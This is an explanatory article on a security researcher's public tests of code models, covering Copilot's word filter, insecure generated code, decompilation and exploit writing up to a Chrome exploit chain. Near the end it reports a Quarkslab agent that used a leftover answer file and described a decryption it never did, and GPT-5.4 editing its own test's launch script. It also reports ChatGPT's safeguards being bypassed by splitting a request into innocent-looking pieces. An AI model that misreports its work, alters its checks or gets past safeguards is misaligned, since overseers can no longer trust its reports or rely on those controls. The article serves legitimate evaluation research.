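# Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's public experiments with code-writing AI models

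## Who is Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, and what did his first tests of Copilot find?

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt is a computer security researcher who posts online as moyix. Since 2021 he has published informal tests of what AI language models can do with code, including whether they can explain compiled programs, find flaws in them and, in a trial of ChatGPT, write an attack on one. He spent about ten years at New York University (NYU) and now works at XBOW, which builds AI agents that attack web applications to find their flaws before criminals do. He therefore has a commercial stake in how capable AI models appear.

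According to *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt's Research Home Page*, he studied mathematics and computer science at Wesleyan University, spent two years as a security analyst and researcher at the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, and received a doctorate from Georgia Tech in 2014. He joined NYU's engineering school in the autumn of 2015. His faculty profile, NYU Tandon's *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, describes research on automating the work of understanding large programs and on memory forensics, the recovery of evidence from a computer's working memory. The older projects on his public code page are in keeping with this research, including one that reads Microsoft's debugging files and another that records malware as it runs. The most popular project there now is a tool for reverse engineering whole programs with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

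He was writing for XBOW by July 2024. XBOW's *Resource center* lists a post of his on breaking cryptography from that month, published two days after the company introduced itself. He was on leave from NYU for a time. Sources describe his role differently. *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, a guest biography on the Smashing Security podcast's site, calls him a Distinguished Engineer, while XBOW's *Why Claude Mythos Changes Cybersecurity Forever* calls him a co-founder and a former NYU professor.

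A few terms recur in his tests. A code model is a language model that can write, complete or explain computer code. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Security researchers practise on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system and recovers a hidden string, the flag. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many generated inputs to software to see which ones make it fail. According to *How to make GIFs* (2021), popular fuzzers such as AFL repeatedly alter a set of starting files, favouring changes that make more of the target program's code run.

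Dolan-Gavitt usually posts the prompt he gave a model, a screenshot or code file of the output, and a short comment. Corrections and second attempts often follow in the replies. In March 2024, he was testing whether Claude, Anthropic's model, could read the source code of a program that opens GIF images and then write a generator of random GIFs for fuzzing it. GIF is an old and well-documented format, so Claude could have written the generator from memory. He therefore asked again without providing the code, and posted the result as *Claude's random GIF generator, without seeing the parser code* (2024). This was a proper control, but he had only one generator from each condition, so a difference between them could still be due to chance. Much of his output has the same limitation, in that readers can repeat a test but seldom have enough material to know how often it would succeed.

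### The blocked words in Copilot

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021. Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The suggestions came from Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, which ran on remote servers. Only an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code ran on the programmer's machine. It uploaded part of the open file and displayed the model's suggestions.

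In August 2021 Dolan-Gavitt read the Copilot extension's code, as anyone who installs an extension can, and found a list of 1,170 hashes. A hash function turns text of any length into a number of fixed size. The same text always gives the same number, and if the function is well designed, it is impractical to work back from the number to the text. Storing hashes therefore lets a program check for a word without containing the word in its code. Copilot's filter turned words into hashes and looked for them on the list.

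This particular function was weak. Dolan-Gavitt reproduced it in a short program that he published as *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (2021), where he labelled it a "dumb JS FP hash" (JS is JavaScript, the language of the extension). The calculation starts from the number 352,960,512. For each character *c* of the word it replaces the running total *t* by

*t* ← (33 × *t*) XOR *c*,

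and keeps only the last 32 binary digits. XOR compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The string "xxx", one of the test cases in his file, comes out as 4db3af78 in hexadecimal notation.

He tried to recover the words by guessing. He wrote the hash function as a plug-in for John the Ripper, a standard password-cracking program, adapting most of the file from another programmer's plug-in. The program takes a candidate word, computes its hash and checks whether the result is on the list. Each guess takes a few arithmetic steps per letter. GitHub did not add a "salt", a random value mixed into each entry before hashing, so he could check one guess against all 1,170 entries at once.

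He recovered nearly all of the words this way. A match does not strictly prove that the guess is the word on GitHub's list, because some strings must share a hash. There are only about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit hashes, but about 8 billion strings of seven letters alone. Dolan-Gavitt marked the plug-in as one that can return false matches. These are unlikely with ordinary words. A wrong guess has roughly one chance in 3.7 million of matching some entry on the list, so someone who tries a dictionary of 100,000 words should expect no accidental matches. But a cracking program can try billions of strings of random letters, so a person needs to check any matches it finds that way.

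Many of the entries were slurs and other offensive terms, but NYU Tandon's *Banned*, the university's summary of the finding, also gives "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as examples. It describes a filter that checked both what the programmer had typed and what Copilot was about to suggest. Dolan-Gavitt's evidence that Copilot acted on the list was a debug log, the running record that an extension keeps for its developers, which showed Copilot suppressing "Israel".

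The oddest entry was q_rsqrt, which appears as "qrsqrt" among the test cases in his cracking program. It is the name of a function in the video game *Quake III Arena* that quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number, known among programmers for its unexplained constant and profane comment. Earlier that summer, users had shown Copilot reproducing the function almost word for word, comments included, which embarrassed GitHub because it was presenting Copilot as a tool that writes new code. Dolan-Gavitt thought GitHub had blocked the name to prevent this from happening again. Such a block would hide that one function without changing what the model had memorized. The timing is consistent with his explanation, since GitHub (2021) published its own first look at rote learning in Copilot's suggestions that August. It quoted an engineer who had compared such systems to "a toddler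 with a photographic memory".

In NYU Tandon's account, Dolan-Gavitt called Copilot's filter "really just a list of bad words" and said parts of it looked more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. He doubted that companies were responding to regulation, though he thought they might want to avoid it. Altruism aside, he thought they feared being the subject of the next viral thread about an AI gone wrong.

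The list caused problems for programmers with innocent reasons to use a listed word. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an archived GitHub discussion, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions on code containing "gender" or "sex", words that any medical or census form may need. One reported this as a bug because the behaviour was unexpected and undocumented. The users blamed hard-coded banned words, as Dolan-Gavitt's finding would suggest, but their complaints alone cannot confirm that the 2021 list was responsible.

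Unlike most of the later tests, this first one examined a product's filter rather than a model's security skill. Dolan-Gavitt did the reverse engineering himself, without Codex, so the result is not evidence of how well the model can find or exploit flaws. It is also better evidence than a screenshot of a model's answer, because anyone with the list and the formula can recompute the hashes and get the same numbers, while a model may answer differently the next time.

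### *Asleep at the Keyboard?*

In the same month, Dolan-Gavitt and four colleagues finished *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), a formal study of how often Copilot's code is insecure. They wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, which they called scenarios, and had Copilot complete each one. They chose situations where a naive completion could easily contain a known type of flaw. For the main experiment, they worked from the annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses published by MITRE, Dolan-Gavitt's former employer.

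For each scenario, the team requested 25 suggestions and discarded those that would not compile or that repeated another, which left 1,689 programs. They checked each program for the one weakness its scenario was about. Where possible they used CodeQL, GitHub's tool for scanning source code for known error patterns, and they checked the rest by hand. About 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 39% of the scenarios, which matters more in practice because a novice is likely to accept the first suggestion.

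| Experiment | Scenarios | Programs | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Small changes to one database prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs, in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

In one of the C scenarios, Copilot had to convert three randomly generated decimal numbers to text. Its top suggestion set aside 32 characters of memory for each, which is enough for most small numbers. But a number of that type can take up to 47 characters when written out in full, plus one to mark the end, so the program could write past the space reserved for it. This flaw is called a buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes use it to run their own code.

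Pearce and colleagues attributed such errors to the way the model works. Codex produces the most likely continuation of the text before it, given the code it learned from, and that continuation may not be safe. Their second experiment supports this explanation. They took a single task, deleting an email address from a database, and varied the surrounding code and comments. They checked the resulting programs for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into an ordinary input field. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When the file already contained another database function, none of 18 programs were vulnerable if that function was written safely, and 17 of 18 were if it was vulnerable. Comments had much less effect, and not always in the expected direction. After a comment saying that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw,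 12 of 25 programs were vulnerable. The team acknowledged that the smaller differences may be noise because there were so few samples, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0 and 17 out of 18.

The 40% figure comes from situations the team picked where mistakes were likely, and real projects give a model much more surrounding code to go on. It is therefore not the share of all Copilot code that was insecure in 2021. The team did not give human programmers the same tasks, so the figure cannot be used to judge whether Copilot was worse than the people it was assisting. Some choices pushed the figure down. The team checked each program for only one weakness and counted an unfinished suggestion as safe unless the flaw was already there. They also ignored whether the code did its job, so a program that did not work could still be counted as secure.

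Later researchers closed that last gap by testing each program for both function and security. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 119 tasks in five programming languages, a hundred times each, producing 380,800 programs. They ran every program twice, once to see whether it worked and once against an input designed to trigger a specific weakness. The prompts did not mention security. Among seven developers' latest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that February. Since 94% of the Gemini programs worked, about three in ten of its working programs were insecure.

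These percentages can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2021, because the tasks and tests differ. The trend within the newer study is a better guide to progress. In every family, the latest model wrote more code that was both working and secure than the earliest one did. OpenAI's share of working but insecure programs fell by about 17 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's share hardly changed, because its models improved at writing working code about as fast as at writing secure code. Nearly every model still copied outside text into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries.

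Santos de Moura and colleagues also found that the context of the code strongly affected its security, much as the Copilot team had five years earlier. One group of tasks required a program to verify a digital signature. In Go, 73% of the working programs did this insecurely, mostly because they accepted any of several signing algorithms instead of only one. In Python the figure was 4%, because the Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm and the models did so.

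## Could the models explain compiled programs?

Programmers write source code, but most commercial software reaches its users as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. A compiler translates source code into machine code and discards what the processor does not need. This includes comments, variable names and most of the type information, which tells a programmer whether a stored value is a number, text or the location of something else in memory. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, point out that compilers also rearrange code for speed, for example by copying a function into the places that call it.

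A decompiler turns a compiled program back into approximate source code. One of the best known is Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency created and gives away. A decompiler can recover the loops, conditions and calculations, and it guesses at types from the way the program uses memory, but it cannot recover variable names or comments. *DeGPT* (Hu, Liang and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a short function that calculates Fibonacci numbers. In the source code, its input is named "number" and a comment states its purpose. Ghidra's version names the input "param_1", adds two variables named "iVar1" and "iVar2", and has no comment. If the developer has also "stripped" the program of its function names, Ghidra labels each function by its address, as in FUN_00101394, and the analyst has to work out what every function is for. Code models had learned from huge amounts of commented code,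 so they seemed well suited to help.

### The "Pop Quiz!" study

In *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?* (2022), Pearce, Tan, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues asked Codex questions about C programs. They began with an informal test on a short program they had written, which waits for network messages and deletes the files in any folder named in a message. Given the source code, Codex correctly described a server that can delete files. The team then compiled the program, ran it through Ghidra and asked again. This time Codex answered that the purpose was to create a backdoor, which the team marked as wrong, although it still identified the variable that held the folder's name. After the team stripped the function names, Codex also gave a network port, 54321, that appears nowhere in the program.

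Open answers are slow to grade, so the team wrote a true/false quiz. They listed 18 capabilities, such as deleting files or encrypting data, and wrote two statements for each, one that the code does it and one that it does not. They asked about 14 programs of their own and a few pieces of real malware, in versions ranging from the original source to stripped and decompiled code. In a separate part, Codex had to name particular variables and values.

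| Part of the study | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the model's settings, on one program | 51,840 | 55.2% |
| True/false quiz, the team's own programs | 50,400 | 49.7% |
| True/false quiz, real malware | 4,320 | 47.1% |
| Finding names and values in scrambled source code | 29,700 | 57.4% |
| Total | 136,260 | 53.4% |

Codex answered 72,754 questions correctly, which the team called a narrow majority. But exactly one statement in each true/false pair is right, so someone who always answered "true" would score 50%, and Codex did no better than that on the main quiz. Assuming that every program had none of the 18 capabilities would have easily beaten Codex. That strategy would get every question right about one of the programs, which only lists the contents of a folder. Shown that program's original source, Codex judged 78% of the positive statements correctly but only 40% of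 the negative ones. It tended to answer "false" to both kinds.

The total of 53.4% is above half because of the tuning runs and the last part, where Codex scored 57%. That is a good result on questions that ask for a variable's name, since guessing would score close to zero, though the figure appears to include some true/false questions. But the last part used no decompiled code, only source code in which the team had replaced some of the names with random letters, so the total is a poor measure of how well Codex understood compiled programs.

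Codex was fairly good at telling whether a program used a network, and in the malware it could often recognise code that started a server. On one of the statements about signal filters, it did no better than chance. A likely reason for the difference is that calls to the operating system keep their names in decompiled code, while a filter becomes arithmetic on numbered variables. The team also found a hint that models could use more than names. They used a related OpenAI model to turn 279 functions from a standard Linux program into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compared each function's source with its decompiled version. The two still tended to match after stripping, though much more weakly than before.

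Pearce and colleagues thought it "astonishing" that an untrained model had done so well, which is hard to reconcile with the main quiz results. Those results better support their practical conclusion that language models were promising but not ready to do reverse engineering without further training or examples.

### ChatGPT and the planted flaw

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 16 December, Dolan-Gavitt, posting as moyix (2022), showed some Ghidra output beside ChatGPT's cleaned-up version. He had the original source for comparison and thought ChatGPT had done very well, especially at renaming variables.

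He found one major error. The code handled entries in a file system, and ChatGPT had named two fields of each entry "id" and "flags". The first was actually a pointer to the parent entry, and the second held the entry's type. Dolan-Gavitt excused the mistake because the code he had pasted could not have revealed the right names. But an analyst without the source cannot tell the invented names from the correct ones, since all look equally plausible.

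ChatGPT also changed what the program did. Dolan-Gavitt had planted a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it anyway. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data in the meantime. Without being asked, ChatGPT added a call to strdup, a standard function that makes a separate copy of a piece of text, so that the program would no longer depend on the released memory. Dolan-Gavitt remarked that the hardest part of using ChatGPT this way might be stopping it from fixing security bugs.

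A programmer improving their own code would welcome the fix, but for an analyst it is an error. The cleaned-up code is supposed to describe a program already running on other people's computers, and that program still has the flaw. Someone who read only the new version would conclude that the function was safe.

This was one function with one planted flaw, so it doesn't show how often such repairs happen. Hu and colleagues later found that 21.9% of a model's attempts to simplify Ghidra's output changed the code's behaviour in a harmful way. The problem persists in newer tools. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) compares decompiled functions from real projects before and after a model rewrote them. Of Ghidra's own versions, 75% compiled and 74% behaved like the original in tests. After a rewrite by LLM4Decompile, a model trained for the purpose, 90% compiled but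 only 62% behaved like the original. Some rewrites of functions with known security flaws no longer crashed on the input that had crashed the original. Dolan-Gavitt had seen the same kind of change by accident, and a tool that only checks whether the code compiles would count it as an improvement.

### Summarising a whole program with GPT-WPRE

ChatGPT had guessed at "id" and "flags" because it had been given only part of the program. The rest would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. For OpenAI's models of the time, this was about 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or at most a couple of hundred lines of code.

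On 31 December 2022 Dolan-Gavitt published a prototype, *GPT-WPRE*, that works around this limit. It first uses Ghidra to decompile every function and build the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It then asks GPT-3 for a one-sentence summary of each function that calls nothing else. Next it gives GPT-3 the code of the functions that call those, together with the summaries it already has. It continues up the call graph until it reaches the function the user asked about. Each request to GPT-3 therefore contains only one function's code and a one-sentence summary of each function it calls.

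Take an invented program with three functions. Function A calls B, and B calls C.

1. C checks that a message is not empty. GPT-3 sees C's code and writes: "Checks that a message is not empty."
2. B reads a message from the network and uses C to check it. GPT-3 sees B's code and the summary of C, and writes: "Reads a network message and rejects it if it is empty."
3. A copies the message into a block of 1,024 bytes. GPT-3 sees A's code and the summary of B, and writes: "Copies a non-empty network message into a 1,024-byte block."

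In the last summary, nothing limits the length of the message, so A may have a buffer overflow. If GPT-3 had described C slightly wrongly, as checking that a message "has a valid length", the summary of B would mention messages of valid length. A would then appear to copy a message whose length another function had already checked, and the description would no longer reveal the overflow. GPT-3 could not correct the mistake at step 3, because C's code is no longer in the prompt by then. If fifty functions called C, the error could appear in all fifty summaries.

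The method loses information even when every sentence is true. Dolan-Gavitt tried it on libpng, a widely used library for reading PNG images. He estimated that summarising all 466 functions would take roughly 784,000 tokens of prompts, about 190 times the model's context window, and cost $16.60. He called this too much for his academic budget and settled for one function and the 71 below it, at an estimated $1.54. The chosen function reads the information that comes before the picture in a PNG file, but neither of the two different summaries of it in his instructions says so. Both list steps such as checking a pointer and computing a checksum.

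If a function was too long for the window, the program cut it into chunks of up to 100 lines, summarised each and combined the summaries. It stopped with an error if functions called each other in a circle. Dolan-Gavitt called it a "little toy prototype" and wrote that he had "tested it on exactly one program". The test program was open source and very common, so its code was probably in GPT-3's training data.

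### Similar tools

Other people were connecting OpenAI's models to decompilers in the same months. Gepetto is a plug-in for IDA Pro, Ghidra's main commercial rival, that explains a function and renames its variables. Hex-Rays' *Gepetto* (2022), the plug-in's catalogue page, dates the release to 4 December, twelve days before Dolan-Gavitt's thread, so the thread cannot have inspired it. According to Pass the SALT's *Gepetto* (2023), the abstract of a talk by the plug-in's developer, the idea came from the release of ChatGPT, and the plug-in cost roughly a dollar a day to run.

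G-3PO did much the same for Ghidra. *Harnessing Large Language Models* (Richards, 2023) credits it to Olivia Lucca Fraser at the security company Tenable. Akshat Parikh built a third tool during a 2022 winter internship at the security firm Trail of Bits. According to Parikh's *Codex Decompiler*, the plug-in can skip Ghidra's decompiler and give the model the disassembly, a plain listing of the processor's instructions. It can also ask the model to look for vulnerabilities. Parikh warned users to check everything, because the output could be "faulty and inconsistent". GPT-WPRE differed from these tools mainly in passing information from one function to the next.

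### What models do with compiled programs in 2026

By 2026 researchers were testing agents, systems in which a model runs Ghidra, debuggers and its own scripts, then uses the results to choose its next step. An agent can therefore test a guess about a program by running the program, which Codex could not do in 2022.

Many of the tests require an answer that a computer can check, which removes the problem of lucky guesses. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) used small practice programs that accept only the right password, file or serial number. Each model had five minutes and three attempts per program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly generated programs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven. None of the 12 had more than 54 lines of source code. GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight puzzles written by hobbyists, and Opus solved two.

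In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering CTF challenges and recorded which stages each attempt reached, to find out where agents get stuck. Opus 4.7 did best, solving 62%. It solved 93% of the easier set, but models could recite some of those flags from the challenge descriptions alone, so its 48% on the harder set is a better measure of its ability. On hard challenges, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what conditions its input had to meet. Spending more money or persisting longer turned only 10% to 15% of the failures into successes. By the end of the year, better models than these were available.

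In a more open-ended task, Grabowski and colleagues hid backdoors in real network software and asked agents to find them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of them. Across all models, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. In one case, Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command on the computer, but decided that this was a normal feature. It never checked the source of the command, which was a message that anyone on the network could send.

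Such scores depend heavily on the set-up. In the ranking on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scores 9% at its ordinary setting and 46%, with no false alarms, at its longest reasoning setting. The benchmark also gives credit for naming the right function, whatever the model's reason for choosing it. A commenter on Hacker News reran one task and saw Claude choose to inspect the password check, where the backdoor was, before it had looked at the program.

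An agent's account of its own work can be wrong even when its answer is right. The security company Quarkslab asked Claude agents to recover hidden text from protected programs. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* reports that in one run, the agent found an answer file the testers had left behind by mistake. The agent returned the correct text and fluently described a decryption it had never carried out. Its reports sounded equally confident whether or not it had done the work.

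Better evidence can help a model explain a compiled program. In *Time Travel Debugging with Codex*, Huang (2026) gave OpenAI's present-day Codex agent the same puzzle twice. With Ghidra and ordinary debugging tools, it worked for nearly two hours and returned a convincing but wrong flag. When it could also search a complete recording of the program's execution, it found the right flag in 50 minutes and confirmed it by entering it in the original program. Each condition was tried only once, so the difference in times is weak evidence.

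The strongest results come from hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games. They aim for "matching" code, which compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original. This used to take a team years for a moderate-sized game. In October 2026 decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as saying that recent models, with guidance and review from people, speed the work up significantly. Requiring an exact match rules out the kind of repair that ChatGPT made in 2022, because an added call to strdup would change the machine code. Matching does not test the names, which the compiler discards, so "id" and "flags" would still pass.

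## Could the models find and exploit security flaws?

Besides understanding a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it and write an input that exploits it. Exploits are easier to grade than explanations of decompiled code, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Between 2022 and 2026, Dolan-Gavitt's tests of whether models could find and exploit flaws went from a classroom exercise to Google's Chrome browser.

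### ChatGPT and the classroom exercise

Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Dolan-Gavitt gave it a simple capture-the-flag challenge to see whether it would write malicious code. The challenge was the kind of problem he would set near the start of a course on vulnerability analysis, according to CyberScoop's *ChatGPT shows promise of using AI to write malware*. ChatGPT recognised a buffer overflow and wrote an exploit for it, but got the number of characters in the input wrong. Dolan-Gavitt spotted the mistake and asked it to re-examine its answer, and its second attempt was correct.

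An invented example shows why the length matters. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and stores a one-byte number immediately after them. The number is normally 0, and the program reveals the flag only if it is 7. The program never checks the length of the name, so a seventeenth character spills over into the number. The attacker needs exactly 16 characters of filler followed by a byte with the value 7. With 15, the 7 lands in the last byte of the name, and with 17, the number is overwritten by a filler character, such as the letter A, which computers store as 65. In either case the flag stays hidden, even if everything else about the answer is right.

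Dolan-Gavitt helped ChatGPT a little, since asking it to look again let it know that something was wrong. A student who couldn't see the error could have given the same hint after running the exploit and watching it fail. The choice of task is a larger limitation. Tutorials are full of beginners' buffer overflows, so ChatGPT had probably learned from many similar solutions, and one success on one exercise is little evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar programs. Dolan-Gavitt expected it to be another couple of years before models could write exploits for real software.

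Whether ChatGPT helped depended on how a user presented the request. It refused to write an exploit that would take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, replying that this was illegal and harmful. But Benjamin Tan, one of Dolan-Gavitt's co-authors on the "Pop Quiz!" study, told CyberScoop that he had bypassed some of the safeguards by asking for a program in separate, innocent-looking pieces.

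### GPT-4 at a hacking contest

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the journalist and security engineer Micah Lee used it in the CTF contest at BSides SF, a San Francisco security conference. In *Capturing the Flag with GPT-4* (2023), Lee describes the three challenges where GPT-4's help was most impressive.

One challenge used secret sharing to split a secret into seven parts, so that recovering it required any five of them. Lee found six on QR codes around the venue and pasted their contents into GPT-4, which wrote a program to combine them. The program printed the flag the first time Lee ran it, even though the challenge used an unusual scheme for turning numbers into letters.

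Another challenge supplied a file of stored data in Perl, a programming language Lee had not used for more than a decade. GPT-4 identified the file and wrote a script to read it. The script failed, and GPT-4 fixed it after seeing the error message. Lee then noticed an encoded flag and a function for decoding it among more than 1,000 lines of output, and told GPT-4 to put them together.

In the last challenge, a program revealed its flag only after the player met a series of strange conditions, such as running it under a different name. Lee ran into ten obstacles, clearing four alone and six with GPT-4's help. Several of GPT-4's suggestions failed before others worked, and Lee had to report each failure and ask for another idea.

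Lee would not have captured several of the contest's flags without GPT-4. But these three puzzles mostly rewarded obscure knowledge and quick scripting, and none required finding a flaw in a large program. Lee could not use GPT-4 for that kind of search because it could not take in a 30-megabyte Android app or the full source code of a web application. It also returned errors when Lee made it obvious that the purpose was hacking. Lee's account is good evidence that GPT-4 could help a skilled player, but it covers the most impressive cases, so it does not show how often GPT-4 succeeded.

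### Claude's GIF generator

In March 2024, Dolan-Gavitt gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, a small open-source GIF decoder and a short program he had written to run it. He asked it to write a generator of random files that would "fully exercise the parsing code", and posted Claude's answer as *Claude 3 writes a fuzzer* (2024).

Such a generator has to make files that are only slightly malformed, because a perfectly valid file seldom triggers a bug and a decoder will reject a badly malformed one before running much of its code. Dolan-Gavitt prepared four versions of his test program to see what the files did: an ordinary one, one that reported memory errors, one that reported operations that the C language leaves undefined, and one that recorded which lines of the decoder ran. The material he published includes no crash reports or coverage figures, so readers can see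 what Claude wrote but not how many bugs it exposed.

The code does allow a comparison with his control, the generator that Claude wrote without seeing the decoder. The decoder rejects any GIF without a global colour table, a palette shared by all the pictures in the file, although the format makes the table optional. The generator written with the decoder in view always declares one, while the control decides at random, so the decoder would reject about half of the control's files before reaching a picture. The generator written with the decoder in view also produces all four types of extension block that the decoder handles, which hold extras such as comments and animation timing, while the control produces only one. Both differences are consistent with Claude having used the code it was shown instead of relying on its memory of the format.

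Claude's generator was still wasteful. At each step it chose with equal probability between adding an extension, adding a picture and ending the file, so a third of its files ended right after the palette. Half contained no picture, because the end of the file was as likely to come first as a picture. This matters less than it would in most programs, because a computer can make thousands of files quickly, but a tester looking for bugs in the picture-reading code would change these odds.

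Dolan-Gavitt tried the same approach on a program that reads VRML, a 1990s text format for three-dimensional scenes, and Claude wrote several versions of a generator for it. VRML is much rarer than GIF, so Claude's training data probably included less code for it, but the VRML specification is also public.

### Old browsers, April 2026

Two years later, the models were doing all of the work. In April 2026, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) posted a series of reports in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 described their exploits for browsers of the 1990s and early 2000s. The browsers were targets in a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges called "Hacks of the Ancients". The player submits a web address, and an automated judge opens it in the old browser and returns the flag only if the page makes the browser run a particular program on the computer.

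| Date on the file | Model | Browser and system | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | GPT-5.4 | Netscape Navigator 5.0, Red Hat Linux 5.2 | Flag, in a local test |
| 13 April | GPT-5.4 | Netscape Navigator 4.07, Red Hat Linux 5.2 | Flag, in a local test, once a licence dialog was out of the way |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4 | Mosaic 2.4, VAX/VMS | Flag, in a local test, after a change to the launch script |
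| 18 April | GPT-5.4 | Internet Explorer 5, Solaris 2.6 | Solved |
| 27 April | GPT-5.5 | Compaq Secure Web Browser, OpenVMS 8.4 | Partial success, no flag |
| 28 April | GPT-5.5 | Internet Explorer 5, Solaris 2.6 | Solved through a different flaw |
| 29 April | GPT-5.5 | Compaq Secure Web Browser, OpenVMS 8.4 | Flag |

In the Netscape 5.0 challenge, described in *Hacks of the Ancients* (2026), GPT-5.4 could read the browser's source code. In the Netscape 4.07 challenge, it worked from decompiled code and used the 5.0 source only as a loose guide. It needed a different flaw from the one it had exploited in 5.0, so it found one and then adapted much of its earlier exploit. The second search was harder, although the model started with a solution to a closely related problem.

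Some of these successes needed changes to the test set-up. According to *Hacks of the Ancients Writeup* (2026), the judge at first did not reach the 4.07 exploit because Netscape's licence had to be accepted first. The exploit worked after a change to the browser's settings and a simulated key press. In the VAX challenge, GPT-5.4 found that the local copy of Mosaic opened in a debugger and edited the launch script to prevent this. Its explanation in *Ancients VAX Broker Writeup* (2026) is that the debugger was a fault in the local copy and not part of the challenge. That is plausible, but a model that can edit its own test can also make the test easier, so a run on an unedited copy would be better evidence.

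The judge's response is more trustworthy than the model's account of its work. An agent can describe steps it never took, as happened in Quarkslab's tests, but it is much less likely to make a browser run the required program by accident. The flag alone is weaker proof for Netscape 4.07, because 5.0 had the same flag and the model had its earlier report. The later report also includes the marker that the judge checks for, which is better evidence that the program ran.

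Dolan-Gavitt's part in these attempts is unclear. The Netscape and Mosaic reports don't name the people who built the challenges, though they refer to "local playtest" runs, which suggests that someone was preparing the challenges for a contest. They also don't include the prompts, any hints from a person or the time the model spent. The durations in two of the reports, 28 and 34 seconds, are only the times the judge took to run the finished exploits.

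The OpenVMS attempt is the most informative because Dolan-Gavitt also posted the failures. On 27 April, GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, had part of an exploit working locally but no flag. By late morning on 29 April, it could reliably run commands on a test copy of the system, but not the exact command the challenge required. About three hours later, he posted a report of a complete solution. Judging the model on the first report would have underestimated what it could do with two more days, but without the prompts it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from Dolan-Gavitt.

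GPT-5.4 also catalogued flaws in Internet Explorer for Solaris and tried to match them to publicly known ones. This was a sensible check, because researchers have published many flaws in old browsers and a model's training data may include some of them. Exploits for VAX computers are much rarer, so training data is less likely to explain the success on the VAX. However, these old browsers lack the protective layers of modern ones, and a single flaw can be enough to take over the computer.

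Unlike Dolan-Gavitt in his posts, other researchers tested the same generation of models repeatedly. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten. No model before Mythos had completed it. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of CTF tasks.

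Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether models could exploit flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. They scored each attempt on five levels, the highest being the ability to run any command on the target computer. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Mythos was well ahead of GPT-5.5, but it was very expensive to run and people occasionally gave it hints.

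### The Chrome exploit

Dolan-Gavitt also posted instructions for a model to find a way out of Chrome's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The task is set under the rules of Google's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. The instructions are not evidence that any model completed the task.

In October 2026, XBOW announced that its researchers had directed agents running OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to build an exploit from three previously unknown flaws in Chrome. The flaws were in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), the code that reads animated images, and the program that handles crashes. Together they let a web page run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user opened the page. This account comes from *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), a report by The Hacker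 News, a security news site unrelated to the Hacker News forum. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a single report. The result therefore doesn't depend on claims of success by the model or by XBOW, which sells this kind of work.

People still played a large part. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas, wrote small demonstrations of the flaws and drafted the exploit. The researchers chose the targets, supplied background, challenged the agents' findings and decided which pieces to combine. Dolan-Gavitt built the winning version with the agents. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) explains that the team split the work into parallel efforts with narrow goals instead of asking one agent for a complete exploit. The result is evidence of what experts can do with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show whether the model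 could have built the exploit alone.

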